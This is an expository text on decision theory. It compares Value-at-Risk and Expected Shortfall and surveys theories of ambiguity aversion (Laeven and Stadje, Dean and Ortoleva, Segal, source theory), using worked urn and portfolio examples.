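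Suppose a portfolio gains $10 with probability 0.90, loses $20 with probability 0.06 and loses $100 with probability 0.04. Its 5% Value-at-Risk is $20, because $20 of capital covers any loss 96% of the time. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% with a loss of $100 and another 1% with a loss of $20, so Expected Shortfall is (4 × 100 + 1 × 20)/5 = $84. If the largest loss were $1,000, Value-at-Risk would still be $20, but Expected Shortfall would be $804.

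*The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2022) reviews the two main criticisms of Value-at-Risk, which are that it is insensitive to the size of extreme losses and that it can penalise diversification. For example, if two independent loans each lose $100 with probability 0.04 and otherwise break even, each has a 5% Value-at-Risk of zero. Together they lose at least $100 with probability 0.078, so the Value-at-Risk of the pair is $100. Expected Shortfall is $80 for each loan and $103.20 for the pair, so it rewards diversification. The Basel accord on banking regulation now includes Expected Shortfall.

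Both measures are weighted integrals of money with the sign reversed. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (Kou and Peng, 2014) gives the corresponding functions for weighting losses. The table converts them to ψ.

| | 5% Value-at-Risk | 5% Expected Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| ψ(p) for p below 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ(p) for p from 0.95 to 1 | 1 | (p − 0.95)/0.05 |
| Continuity (A3) | Fails | Holds |
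| Strict dominance (A4) | Fails | Fails |

Expected Shortfall fails strict dominance because it ignores everything outside the worst 5%. In the example, it stays at $84 even if the $10 gain becomes $1,000. If strict dominance applied only to sure sums, Expected Shortfall would satisfy the axioms. Even without that change, a regulator could satisfy them by putting 99% weight on Expected Shortfall and 1% on the average loss, since ψ would then be strictly increasing.

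Value-at-Risk also needs a weaker continuity axiom. A bet that loses $100 with probability exactly 0.05, and otherwise pays nothing, has a 5% Value-at-Risk of zero, so a person who ranks bets by this measure prefers it to a sure loss of $50. If the probability of losing is even slightly above 0.05, Value-at-Risk is $100 and the preference reverses. This violates A3, which requires a strict preference between objective bets to hold after any small enough change in the odds. Laeven and Stadje mention Value-at-Risk among the measures that their theory covers, but their theorem requires a continuous ψ. *Rating criteria, risk measures, and risk consistency* (2025) similarly shows that, for measures that depend on a bet's distribution under several scenarios, one continuity condition holds exactly when the weighting function is continuous.

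Kou and Peng's axioms may offer a way to weaken A3. They require monotonicity and independence for comonotonic bets, but their only continuity condition is about truncating extreme payoffs, and it holds automatically for bounded bets. These axioms give a weighted integral whose weighting function may jump. If utility is linear, their lemma could replace Yaari's theorem in Laeven and Stadje's proof. The other steps would still work, since monotonicity and the rule for adding constants already ensure that small changes in payoffs have small effects on value.

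Linear utility is an extra assumption here because the method for finding u needs an event with known odds whose weight lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a step-shaped ψ gives every event a weight of 0 or 1. A person who ranks objective bets by Value-at-Risk therefore treats any two-outcome bet as equal to one of its payoffs, and never reveals which payoff lies halfway between them in utility. The method does work for Expected Shortfall, where an event with probability 0.975, for example, has a weight of ½.

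No other method would recover u from objective bets either, because every increasing u ranks them the same way. This follows from ordinal covariance, which means that applying any increasing function to the payoffs applies the same function to the quantile. Bellini and Peri (2021), in *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles*, recall Christopher Chambers's characterisation of quantiles by this property. *Quantiles under ambiguity and risk sharing* (2024) calls the property ordinality and shows that, for bets with unknown odds, it alone characterises Choquet quantiles. These divide events into those that are likely enough and those that are not, and value a bet at the highest sum that it is likely enough to reach.

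Ordinality thus provides a foundation for Value-at-Risk under ambiguity that does not depend on u, but it conflicts with averaging over states. If two equally likely states have quantiles of $0 and $100, the average is $50, whose square root is about 7.1. Taking square roots first gives quantiles of 0 and 10, which average 5. Laeven and Stadje's formula satisfies ordinality if c is zero for every Q, since V is then the worst quantile in any state, but generally not if the formula averages over states. When no odds are stated, a theorem by Rostek, described in *Eliciting reference measures of law-invariant functionals* (2025), derives both a probability and a quantile level from choices.

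Continuity also affects whether anyone can check forecasts of a risk measure. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the best expected score to forecasters who report its true value, as squared error does for the mean. Kou and Peng prove that the only elicitable weighted integrals are the mean and the quantiles. Since A3 rules out quantiles, the mean is the only elicitable risk measure that the printed axioms allow with linear utility. Expected Shortfall is not elicitable alone, although a supervisor can score joint forecasts of it and Value-at-Risk. Kou and Peng recommend the median of the tail instead of its mean. For the 5% tail, the median is the 2.5% Value-at-Risk, $100 for the portfolio above.

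### Risk measures with unknown odds

Laeven and Stadje's theory adds ambiguity by calculating a risk measure in each state and then averaging over the states under a pessimistic belief. Let ρ(w) be the capital that Value-at-Risk or Expected Shortfall requires in state w. The robust requirement is

max over Q of { E_Q[ρ] − c(Q) }.

Their formula for robust Value-at-Risk takes a minimum and adds the penalty. That would be right for a value, but Value-at-Risk measures a loss, so the minimum would favour beliefs that make the portfolio look safe.

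Suppose Expected Shortfall is $20 million in a calm market and $100 million in a stressed one, and the reference belief gives stress a probability of 0.1. The average is $28 million. With an entropy penalty and θ equal to $50 million, the robust requirement is $36.7 million. The worst-case belief raises the probability of stress to about 0.355. The average under that belief is $48.4 million, and subtracting the penalty of $11.7 million gives the requirement.

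Averaging a risk measure over states can give a different result from applying it to the overall distribution. Suppose a stressed market and a calm one are equally likely, and a portfolio loses $100 with probability 0.10 in the stressed market and never loses in the calm one. Its 5% Expected Shortfall is $100 in the stressed market and $0 in the calm one, so the average is $50. But the overall probability of loss is 5%, so the pooled distribution has an Expected Shortfall of $100. The theory provides a foundation for averaging across states but not for pooling the distributions. It also covers the common practice of taking the worst value over a list of candidate distributions, since each distribution can be a state and c can be zero for every Q.

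### Mean-risk criteria

Investors often score a portfolio by its expected return minus a measure of its risk. When the odds are known, this fits the theory well. The mean is the weighted integral for the function p, so if ψ is the function for Expected Shortfall, the mean minus Expected Shortfall is twice the weighted integral for (p + ψ(p))/2. This function is continuous and strictly increasing, so the criterion satisfies even the strict form of dominance.

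Laeven and Stadje claim that their theory also covers such criteria when the odds are unknown. Their formula is the mean under a fixed probability P, minus the minimum over Q of E_Q[J] + c(Q). The sign is wrong, because the minimum is already a value and not a risk. If utility is linear, any sure sum m would score m − m = 0. The corrected criterion adds the minimum:

E_P[v] + min over Q of { E_Q[J] + c(Q) }.

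This still conflicts with monotonicity. One example has two states that are equally likely under P, where J is the average of the worst half of outcomes in each state and c is zero for every Q.

| Bet | Mean under P | Worst-half average under the worst Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 at even odds, in both states | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A sure 0.5, in both states | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The lottery in one state, a sure 0.5 in the other | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

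The lottery and the sure 0.5 are equally good, so monotonicity requires a bet that yields one of them in each state to be as good as either. The criterion gives this bet 0.75 instead of 1. Every preference in Laeven and Stadje's theorem satisfies monotonicity, so no choice of u, ψ and c can reproduce this criterion. Monotonicity fails because the criterion evaluates the mean and the risk under different beliefs, so no single number describes how good a lottery is within a state.

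An investor can avoid the problem by using the same Q for both parts. The criterion is then the minimum over Q of E_Q[M + J] + c(Q), where M(w) is the mean in state w. Under this criterion the mixed bet scores 1. This version fits the theory, but it requires the investor to doubt the expected return as much as the risk. The claim therefore holds for mean-risk criteria with known odds and for robust ones that use the same Q for both parts, but not for the formula that Laeven and Stadje give.

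The form of c also affects how much an investor buys. Santos and colleagues report a 2013 finding by Mario Brandtner that an investor who trades off the mean against Expected Shortfall or a similar measure tends to choose extremes. If short selling is impossible, they put either everything or nothing into the risky portfolio, because the mean and risk terms both grow in proportion to the amount invested.

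A set of priors preserves this proportionality, but an entropy penalty does not. Suppose each dollar invested in J gains 20 cents in one state and loses 10 cents in the other. An investor whose priors give the good state a probability from 0.4 to 0.6 expects to gain at least 2 cents per dollar, and would borrow without limit to invest. If the lowest probability were 0.3, the worst-case expectation would be a loss of 1 cent per dollar, and they would invest nothing. An investor with an entropy penalty and even odds as the reference belief would invest θ log 2/0.3, or about 2.3θ, which is about $2,310 if θ is $1,000.

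### Coherent risk measures in a single stage

Expected Shortfall belongs to the class of coherent risk measures, which Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced in 1999. Coherent measures satisfy four conditions:

- a position that never pays less has no more risk;
- adding a sure sum reduces the risk by that sum;
- doubling a position doubles its risk;
- the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

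A weighted integral gives a coherent measure if ψ is convex. For example, with ψ(p) = p², a lottery's value is the expected minimum of two independent draws from it.

A coherent measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of probabilities. For 5% Expected Shortfall, the set contains every probability that makes no event more than 20 times as likely as it is under P. The formula is the same as for a person with linear utility, no aversion to risk and a set of priors, so Expected Shortfall can be read as a measure of ambiguity aversion. Laeven and Stadje call this reading formally correct but perhaps unnatural, since people who calculate Expected Shortfall usually take the distribution as given.

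Choices can settle which reading is right in a two-stage model, but not in a single-stage one. Suppose Ann and Ben have linear utility and the state is the colour of the ball drawn from Urn I. Ann averages the worst half of outcomes when the odds are known, so her ψ(p) is 2p − 1 for p above ½ and 0 below it, and she believes that red has probability ½. Ben has ψ(p) = p and considers every probability of red from 0 to 1.

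| | $100 with an even chance from Urn II | $100 if the ball from Urn I is red |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0 | $50 |
| Ben | $50 | $0 |

A single-stage model has only two outcomes, winning and losing, and would describe Ann's view of Urn II and Ben's view of Urn I with the same set of priors.

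## Other theories that drop expected utility for known odds

Ann is cautious about known odds and Ben about unknown ones. A theory for someone who is cautious about both needs a separate part for each attitude, and Laeven and Stadje's is one of several with both parts. The others differ mainly in how they define a mixture of bets, which affects which attitudes to known odds they allow.

### Mixing probabilities on a subjective scale

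Fan Wang (2022), in *Rank-Dependent Utility Under Multiple Priors*, reached a very similar formula at about the same time. The main version is the one Laeven and Stadje derive from A7°, with rank-dependent utility in each state and a set of priors. Wang also extends the formula to variational and multiplier preferences, which adds an ambiguity index.

The justifications differ more than the formulas do. Wang starts from acts and keeps Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for them. For known odds, according to Laeven and Stadje, Wang adds probability trade-off consistency. This axiom requires that a person's trade-offs between the probabilities of some ranked payoffs not depend on the other payoffs. For example, if raising the chance of a prize from 0.10 to 0.50 matters to a person exactly as much as raising it from 0.50 to 0.70, the two improvements must still matter equally when the rest of the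 lottery changes.

Such comparisons measure probability on a subjective scale, much as the halfway method measures money. For the person above, who could have ψ(p) = p², a 50% chance lies halfway between 10% and 70%. Wang replaces ordinary mixtures of lotteries with mixtures on this scale. One way to build such a mixture is to set the chance of receiving more than each sum t so that its weight is the average of the corresponding weights in the two lotteries. The value of the mixture is then the average of the two lotteries' values.

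An ordinary coin toss doesn't have this property. Someone with this ψ and linear utility values an even chance of $100 at $25, but values a coin toss between that bet and a sure $25 at only $18.75. The subjective mixture of the two is worth $25. Uncertainty aversion can therefore apply to all acts without ruling out Allais's choices. The drawback is that the subjective mixture is harder to picture than Laeven and Stadje's payoff mixture, which a person could hold as a share of each bet.

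### One hedging axiom for lotteries and acts

Dean and Ortoleva (2017), in *Allais, Ellsberg, and preferences for hedging*, derive caution about both known and unknown odds from a single axiom. Like Laeven and Stadje, they mix payoffs by utility and find the halfway amount from certainty equivalents, but they always use a fair coin. In place of A8, they require that the order of mixing makes no difference. For four sums x, z′, z″ and y, ranked from best to worst, one coin toss pays x or z′ and another pays z″ or y. A third coin toss pays the certainty equivalent of the first bet or of the second. Swapping z′ and z″ in the first two bets must make the third bet neither better nor worse.

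Extending this to lotteries is harder because a lottery specifies the odds of each payoff but, unlike a random variable, not which draw produces it. The mixture of two lotteries therefore depends on how their payoffs line up. Dean and Ortoleva allow every joint distribution and define the mixture as the set of all the results. The table shows the mixture of an even chance of $10 and another lottery with the same odds, for a person with linear utility.

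| How the two lotteries line up | Half of each pays | Value if ψ(p) = p² | Value if ψ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both win together | $10 or $0, at even odds | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Independently | $10, $5 or $0, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | $3.13 | $6.88 |
| One wins when the other loses | $5 for certain | $5.00 | $5.00 |

Their hedging axiom requires that if two bets are equally good, every bet in the mixture set of the two is at least as good as either. An act is a mixture of two others if, in each state, its lottery is a mixture of their lotteries. The pessimist in the third column satisfies the axiom, and the optimist in the last column violates it. An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the rows, however curved their utility, because every row has the same expected utility. For riskless bets the axiom amounts to A6.

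Dean and Ortoleva also assume that mixing two acts with the same sure sum, at any weight, preserves their ranking. Together with standard conditions, these axioms are equivalent to

V = min over Q in C of E_Q[U*], where U*(w) = min over ψ in Ψ of ∫ u(v) dν_ψ.

C is a set of priors, as before, and Ψ is a set of convex weighting functions. The person evaluates each lottery with the function in Ψ that gives it the lowest value, and then evaluates the act with the prior in C that gives the act the lowest value.

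The proof treats the known-odds draw as another unknown state. Each act becomes a function of w and a number between 0 and 1, and the hedging axiom becomes uncertainty aversion over both together. A theorem by Ghirardato and colleagues then gives a set of probabilities on the pair. For bets that depend only on the number, with the best payoffs on the lowest numbers, the relevant probabilities put extra weight on high numbers, and each has a convex cumulative distribution ψ. Convex weighting of known odds is thus formally a kind of ambiguity aversion about the draw, just as Expected Shortfall is a worst case over a set of probabilities.

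Having several weighting functions allows behaviour that rank-dependent utility excludes. Dean and Ortoleva compare a lottery that pays $0, $1 or $10,000 with equal probability with another that pays $0, $9,999 or $10,000. Rank-dependent utility must give the payoffs the same weights in both lotteries because their ranks are the same, although the middle payoff is nearly the worst in one and nearly the best in the other. If Ψ contains one function that gives the best, middle and worst payoffs weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and another that gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, a person with linear utility uses the first for the $1 lottery, which is worth $1,000.40, and the second for the $9,999 lottery, which is worth $3,999.80. Each extra dollar on the middle payoff adds 40 cents to the value up to $5,000 and 20 cents above it, whereas the rate would be constant under rank-dependent utility.

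In return for this flexibility, every function in Ψ must be convex. Convexity rules out choices that go against Allais's pattern, but it also rules out the inverse-S shape that L&S's theory permits. Neither theory contains the other, and they overlap where Ψ has one member and the ambiguity index takes only the values 0 and infinity.

The hedging axiom doesn't guarantee Ellsberg's choices either, because a person like Ann, who is pessimistic only about known odds, satisfies it and prefers Urn I. Wakker had pointed out in 2001 that these choices depend on how pessimistic a person is about unknown odds compared with known ones, and the hedging axiom doesn't compare the two. Dean and Ortoleva obtain Ellsberg's choices by adding another axiom.

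### One stage with some known odds

Van Oosten and Wang (Ruodu Wang, a different author) call their single-stage theory Choquet rank-dependent utility. It goes back to a 1995 paper by Amos Tversky and Craig Fox. If ν(A) is the matching probability of an event A, the value of a bet X is

V = ∫ u(X) d(g∘ν),

where g is the weighting function for known probabilities, written ψ elsewhere. The integral adds up utility in layers, as Quiggin's does, and the weight on each layer is g applied to the matching probability of getting at least that much. For known-odds events, ν is the known probability, so the formula becomes rank-dependent utility. For other events, ν need not be additive, and may give red and black 0.4 each.

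Matching probabilities make attitudes to ambiguity easy to measure. If a person finds a bet on A as good as a known 40% chance of the same prize, u and g affect both sides equally and cancel. An experimenter can therefore compare two people's ambiguity aversion even if they weight known odds differently.

The main axiom is that two equally good bets remain equally good after an even utility mixture with a third bet, if all three are comonotonic. The third bet may be ambiguous. This doesn't conflict with Laeven and Stadje's four urns, because comonotonic here means that the bets never move in opposite directions anywhere in the state space, including across different urn contents. Suppose urns A and B hold 25 red balls between them and the random number is 12. If A holds 15 of the red balls, the bet on A pays and the bet on B doesn't. If A holds 10, the reverse happens. The two bets are therefore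 not comonotonic in this stronger sense, and the axiom doesn't apply to them.

Van Oosten and Wang allow any continuous, strictly increasing g. They show that g must be convex, and u concave, if a person always likes to diversify, meaning that averaging the money payoffs of two equally good bets gives a bet at least as good as either. Lara Buchak proposed another set of axioms for the same theory in 2025. Buchak assumes that matching probabilities exist, which Van Oosten and Wang prove, but doesn't take the known probabilities as given.

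However, Mark Machina showed in 2009 that adding up layers creates new paradoxes for Schmeidler's theory. The same reasoning applies here because g∘ν is itself a non-additive probability. Suppose an urn holds ten balls marked 1 or 2 and ten marked 3 or 4, with the proportions within each ten unknown.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread bet | $50 | $100 | $50 | $0 |
| Packed bet | $50 | $50 | $100 | $0 |

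Both bets pay at least $50 on 1, 2 and 3, and both pay $100 on a single number. The person knows nothing that distinguishes 2 from 3, so the layers have equal weights and the theory requires the person to be indifferent between the bets. But the packed bet concentrates the ambiguity in one half of the urn, and a person might well care about that.

Laeven and Stadje's formula can distinguish the two bets. Suppose the state is the composition, and 2 and 3 each appear on either three or seven balls, independently and with equal probability under the reference belief. With utility rising linearly from 0 for $0 to 1 for $100, ψ(p) = p² and an entropy penalty with θ = 0.1, the spread bet is worth $29.40 and the packed bet $27.90. Wang reports that the multiple-priors version with rank-dependent utility is also compatible with the choices Machina had in mind.

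### A weighting function for each source

Source theory keeps ordinary probabilities and lets their weighting depend on where the uncertainty comes from. A source is a group of events with a common origin, such as draws from Urn I. *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023) gives each source its own function for weighting Savage's subjective probabilities. The theory requires neither two-stage bets nor expected utility for known odds.

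Suppose a person gives red a probability of ½ in both of Ellsberg's urns, weights Urn II by p² and Urn I by p³, and has linear utility. A $100 bet on red is worth $25 from Urn II and $12.50 from Urn I, and the same holds for black. This removes Ellsberg's contradiction, which relied on equal probabilities having equal weights. The weighting functions for the two urns may also cross, so that the person prefers unknown odds when winning is unlikely and known odds otherwise. Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues (2010) introduced the source method to measure such variation, which a single number for ambiguity aversion would not capture.

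Source theory and Choquet rank-dependent utility agree about any single source. If the matching probability of an Urn I event is a function h(p) of its subjective probability p alone, then the weighting function for Urn I is g(h(p)). For example, suppose a person gives red from Urn I a subjective probability of ½, matches it to a known 40% chance, and weights known probabilities by squaring them. Red then gets a weight of 0.4² = 0.16.

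The three-colour urn is harder to model because it combines known and unknown odds. With one function for the whole urn, preferring red to black implies that red is more probable, while preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is. A modeller can treat red and "black or yellow" as one source, and black and "red or yellow" as another. But a bet that pays a different amount on each colour belongs to neither source, so evaluating it requires a further rule.

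### Ambiguity as a compound lottery

Uzi Segal's 1987 theory is older than all of these and does not include a separate attitude to ambiguity. *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) restates it. As in the smooth model, the person gives a weight to each probability model. A bet is then a compound lottery, in which the first draw selects the model and the second selects the state. The person replaces the lottery under each model with its certainty equivalent, then uses the same rule to find the certainty equivalent of the resulting lottery over sums of money.

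Suppose again that Urn I contains 30 or 70 red balls with equal probability, and that the person has linear utility and ψ(p) = p². A $100 bet on red is worth $9 if 30 balls are red and $49 if 70 are. An even chance of $9 or $49 is worth $9 + 0.25 × $40 = $19, and the bet on black is worth the same. A $100 bet on either color from Urn II, where the odds are known to be even, is worth $25, so the person makes Ellsberg's choices.

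Under expected utility, the two steps would give the same value as a single lottery with the average odds, and the person would be indifferent between the urns. So in this theory, only someone who violates independence when the odds are known can make Ellsberg's choices. The other theories in this section allow Ellsberg's choices with or without Allais's.

Surprisingly, the theory implies that a person in extreme ignorance is indifferent between the urns. If the person thinks that Urn I is either all red or all black, each model gives a sure sum, so the weighting has an effect only once and the bet is worth $25. By contrast, maxmin expected utility with every composition possible would value the bet on Urn I at nothing.

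Segal proved that a convex weighting function, under some further conditions, produces Ellsberg's choices for bets with one good prize and one bad one. This doesn't extend to all bets. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain only green balls or equal numbers of red and black balls, and a bet pays $25 on green, $100 on red and nothing on black. The person above values the bet at $25 under each model, and so at $25 overall. If the urn were known to be half green, a quarter red and a quarter black, the person would value the same bet at $18.75, and so prefers the unknown urn.

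Evren proves that aversion to ambiguity for every set of states and every weighting of the models requires negative certainty independence. Under this axiom, a lottery that is at least as good as a sure sum remains so when both are mixed in the same way with a third lottery. Rank-dependent utility generally violates it. The preferences that satisfy it are those of cautious expected utility, in which a person has several utility functions and values each lottery by the one that gives the lowest certainty equivalent. The result counts against combining Segal's theory with probability weighting if the aim is to predict ambiguity aversion in every case, though Ellsberg thought such a prediction might be too strong.

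### The theories compared

| Theory | Basic objects | Form of mixing | Weighting of known odds | General ambiguity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Stadje | Random variables in two stages | Utilities of payoffs | One function of any shape, continuous and increasing | Yes |
| Wang | Acts | Probabilities on a subjective scale | One function, from probability trade-offs | Yes, in the extended version |
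| Dean and Ortoleva | Acts with finitely many states | Utilities of payoffs, for every joint distribution | A set of convex functions | No, a set of priors |
| Van Oosten and Wang | Single-stage bets, some with known odds | Utilities of payoffs, for comonotonic bets | One function of any shape, continuous and strictly increasing | No, matching probabilities |
| Baillon and colleagues | Single-stage bets | None | A separate function for each source | No, subjective probabilities |
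| Segal | Bets as compound lotteries | None | The same function at both steps, convex in Segal's result | No, weights on models |

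## When a preference counts as ambiguity-averse

When a person weights known odds, a choice between Ellsberg's urns depends on that weighting as well as on their attitude to ambiguity, so the choice alone does not reveal ambiguity aversion. Theorists therefore define ambiguity aversion by comparing one person with another, but they disagree about who should serve as the neutral standard.

### Comparing two people

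Under the definition Laeven and Stadje use, one person is more ambiguity averse than another if, whenever the first accepts an ambiguous bet over an objective one, the second does too.

Jewitt and Mukerji (2011), in *Ordering Ambiguous Acts*, note that such a definition can compare two people only if they rank lotteries the same way. An objective bet is a special case of an ambiguous one, so the bolder person shares all the cautious person's weak preferences among objective bets. The bolder person also shares the strict ones. If the cautious person strictly prefers lottery L to lottery M, they still prefer it after a small enough cut in all of L's payoffs. The bolder person then finds the reduced L at least as good as M, and so by dominance strictly prefers L to M. The two people therefore have the same utility u and the same weighting function ψ. The definition cannot compare Ann and Ben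 from the Expected Shortfall example, because they disagree about the value of a known even chance.

Laeven and Stadje prove that, when two people have the same u and ψ, one is more cautious than the other exactly when their ambiguity index c is no higher at any probability Q. Lowering c reduces the value of ambiguous bets and leaves objective bets unchanged, so a lower index implies more caution. Conversely, the more cautious person's certainty equivalent m for a bet with no objective risk cannot exceed the other person's. The smallest index at Q is the largest value, across such bets, of u(m) minus the bet's expected utility under Q, so lower certainty equivalents give a lower index.

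If two people have sets of priors, the more ambiguity-averse one has the set that contains the other's. If they have entropy penalties around the same reference belief, the more averse one has the smaller θ. Many pairs of people can't be ranked. For example, someone whose priors for red run from 0.3 to 0.5 is neither more nor less averse than someone whose priors run from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Who is neutral?

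Calling a person ambiguity averse requires an ambiguity-neutral person for comparison. Yaari's 1969 paper treats risk aversion the same way. Sure sums carry no risk, a person who ranks bets by their average payoff is risk neutral, and anyone more averse to risk than such a person is risk averse. For ambiguity, a theorist must likewise choose which bets are unambiguous and which preferences are ambiguity neutral.

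Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, use sure sums and expected utility with a single belief as benchmarks, because they think these are the only choices that are obviously right in every problem. They compare only people with the same u, which they can check from choices. Every maxmin expected utility preference is averse by this definition. But so is a person with ψ(p) = p² who faces only known odds, because that person values an even chance of winning at 0.25, while the neutral person values it at 0.5. Ghirardato and Marinacci accept this consequence and suggest the name "chance aversion" for readers who object.

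*A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion* (Epstein, 1999) does not count Allais's choices as ambiguity aversion. Its neutral person is probabilistically sophisticated, Mark Machina and David Schmeidler's term for someone who assigns a probability to every event and ranks bets only by the resulting distributions of payoffs, using any rule that respects dominance. Such a person can make Allais's choices but not Ellsberg's. The modeller designates a set of unambiguous events, such as draws from Urn II, instead of relying on sure sums. The neutral person must agree with the actual person about all bets on these events, and so weights their odds in the same way.

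The set of unambiguous events must contain complements and unions of disjoint events, but it need not contain the intersection of two of its events. Epstein uses an example from Jiankang Zhang, in which an urn holds 100 balls of four colours. Exactly 50 are red or blue, and exactly 50 are green or blue. "Red or blue" and "green or blue" each have probability 1/2, but the probability of "blue" is unknown.

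Ghirardato and Marinacci object with the example of a person with linear utility who bets on the color drawn from an urn of unknown composition, and who values a $1 bet on red and a $1 bet on black at 25 cents each. If only sure sums are unambiguous, this person is probabilistically sophisticated, with a belief of ½ in each color and a ψ for which ψ(½) = ¼. But part of the discount from the 50-cent expected value may well come from the unknown composition.

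This difficulty arises generally when there are finitely many states. A benchmark values bets more highly than the person does if its weighting function is optimistic enough, and less highly if it is pessimistic enough. Almost every preference based on a non-additive probability therefore counts as both ambiguity averse and ambiguity loving, and so as neutral.

Draws with known odds show whether the weighting or ambiguity explains the discount. The weighting explains it if the person also values a known even chance at 25 cents, and ambiguity explains it if they value that chance at 50 cents. Ghirardato and Marinacci agree that Epstein's definition is more precise when such draws are available, but doubt that a modeller can identify unambiguous events from choices alone. Someone may discount a weather forecast because they distrust the forecaster, or because they trust the forecast fully but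 dislike risk, and their bets might look the same in both cases.

A two-stage model includes draws with known odds, so Laeven and Stadje could have used Epstein's benchmark for neutrality, probabilistic sophistication. Instead, their neutral person has a single belief P′ on the states and ranks bets by E_P′[J], where J(w) is the rank-dependent utility in state w. They reject probabilistic sophistication because a person who always assumes the worst state can satisfy it but is hardly neutral. With finitely many states, all of positive probability under P′, this person judges a bet whose payoff depends only on the state by its lowest payoff. Two such bets with the same distribution under P′ have the same lowest payoff, so the person is probabilistically sophisticated about the states.

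This objection holds only if the test is confined to riskless bets. A worst-case person with ψ(p) = p values a bet on red and a bet on black from Urn I at zero each, and an even chance from Urn II at one half. Under any single probability, red or black has a probability of at least one half, so no single probability explains all three values. This person is therefore not neutral under Epstein's definition, with draws from Urn II as unambiguous events.

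Laeven and Stadje also show that sophistication about the states is compatible with caution. They call P′ a reference measure if the person is indifferent between bets that have the same distribution under P′. If P′ has no atoms, the states include events of every probability. In their theory, P′ is then a reference measure exactly when the person never gains from spreading out the utility of a riskless bet without changing its mean. For example, a sure utility of ½ must be at least as good as a utility of 1 on an event of probability ½ and 0 otherwise. A person with an entropy penalty meets this condition and strictly prefers the sure utility.

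The dispute matters less for people who do not weight known probabilities. Laeven and Stadje cite Strzalecki's theorem that, if some non-trivial events are unambiguous, a variational preference that is neutral in Epstein's sense must be an expected utility preference.

Laeven and Stadje prove (Proposition 4.3) that every preference satisfying their axioms is ambiguity averse. The index c is zero at some belief P′, so V never exceeds E_P′[J]. An ambiguity-neutral person with belief P′ and the same u and ψ therefore values every ambiguous bet at least as highly, and every objective bet identically.

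### Averse, but preferring the unknown urn

Suppose Clara has ψ(p) = p², and that winning has utility 1 and losing 0. A known urn is half red. An unknown urn is either 25% or 75% red, equally likely under her reference belief. The bet on red from the known urn is worth 0.25. For the unknown urn, J is 0.0625 or 0.5625, depending on the composition. If Clara is neutral in Laeven and Stadje's sense, she values the bet at the average, 0.3125, and prefers the unknown urn. By symmetry, she also prefers the unknown urn for a bet on black.

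Clara makes Ellsberg's choices only if her caution about the composition outweighs the gain from a convex ψ, as with the earlier urn of 30 or 70 red balls. If q is the lowest probability that her priors give to the favourable composition, the bet is worth 0.0625 + 0.5q, which is below 0.25 only if q is below 0.375.

| Clara's attitude to the composition | Value of red from the unknown urn | Preferred urn |
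|---|---|---|
| Single belief of ½ | 0.3125 | Unknown |
| Priors from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.2875 | Unknown |
| Priors from 0.375 to 0.625 | 0.25 | Neither |
| Priors from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2125 | Known |
| Entropy penalty, θ = 1 | 0.282 | Unknown |
| Entropy penalty, θ = 0.3 | 0.219 | Known |

Under Proposition 4.3, Clara is ambiguity averse in every row, though in the first row she is also neutral. With the entropy penalty, she prefers the known urn only if θ is below about 0.48, a threshold proportional to the utility of the prize. At θ = 0.3, if winning has a utility of 0.5 instead of 1, the known urn is worth 0.125 and the unknown one 0.131, so Clara switches to the unknown urn.

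If the state is the colour drawn, the bet on red has a certain payoff in each state, and its value is the lowest probability of red among Clara's priors. She therefore makes Ellsberg's choice only if one of her priors gives the winning colour a probability below 0.25, so priors from 0.3 to 0.7 are no longer enough. With an entropy penalty centred on even odds, she makes that choice only if θ is below about 0.41.

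A person can also make Ellsberg's choices without being ambiguity-averse in Laeven and Stadje's sense. For example, an ambiguity-neutral person with the optimistic weighting ψ(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² values the known urn at 0.75 and the unknown urn, again with compositions of 25% or 75%, at 0.6875.

Epstein had found a similar gap in Schmeidler's theory, where theorists commonly took a convex non-additive probability to mean ambiguity aversion. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a person might give red a weight of 1/12, black and yellow 1/6 each, "black or yellow" 1/3, and the other two pairs ½ each. These weights are convex, but the person prefers black to red and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern. Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that this person does not treat red as having known odds. The weights of red and "black or yellow" sum to 5/12, whereas in their definition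 the weights of an unambiguous event and its complement sum to one.

### Linking the two attitudes

Dean and Ortoleva obtain Ellsberg's choices from an extra axiom, preference for objective risk, which connects their set of priors to their set of weighting functions. Under this axiom, there is some probability π on the states such that the person would like every act at least as much if π became the known odds. If an act yields lotteries in some states, the comparison uses their certainty equivalents. They prove that, given dominance, monotonicity and continuity, the axiom is equivalent to ambiguity aversion relative to a neutral person who treats subjective probabilities like known ones.

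In their representation, the axiom holds if and only if the set of priors contains some prior π together with all its distorted versions. Suppose π gives red and black ½ each, and ψ(½) = ¼. The distorted probability of red is ¼ when red wins and ¾ when black wins, so the priors' probabilities of red must range at least from ¼ to ¾. If the state is the colour drawn, Clara stops preferring the unknown urn exactly when the priors cover this range.

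If the state is the composition, the axiom is a stronger condition than Ellsberg's choices. A set of priors from 0.3 to 0.7 makes Clara prefer the known urn but violates the axiom for every π. An entropy penalty with a strictly convex ψ always violates it, because at small stakes the penalty has almost no effect while the weighting still has one.

Dean and Ortoleva keep the axiom optional. They see an advantage in their main theory allowing the opposite of Ellsberg's choices, because Tversky and Fox (1995) reported such behaviour in some settings.

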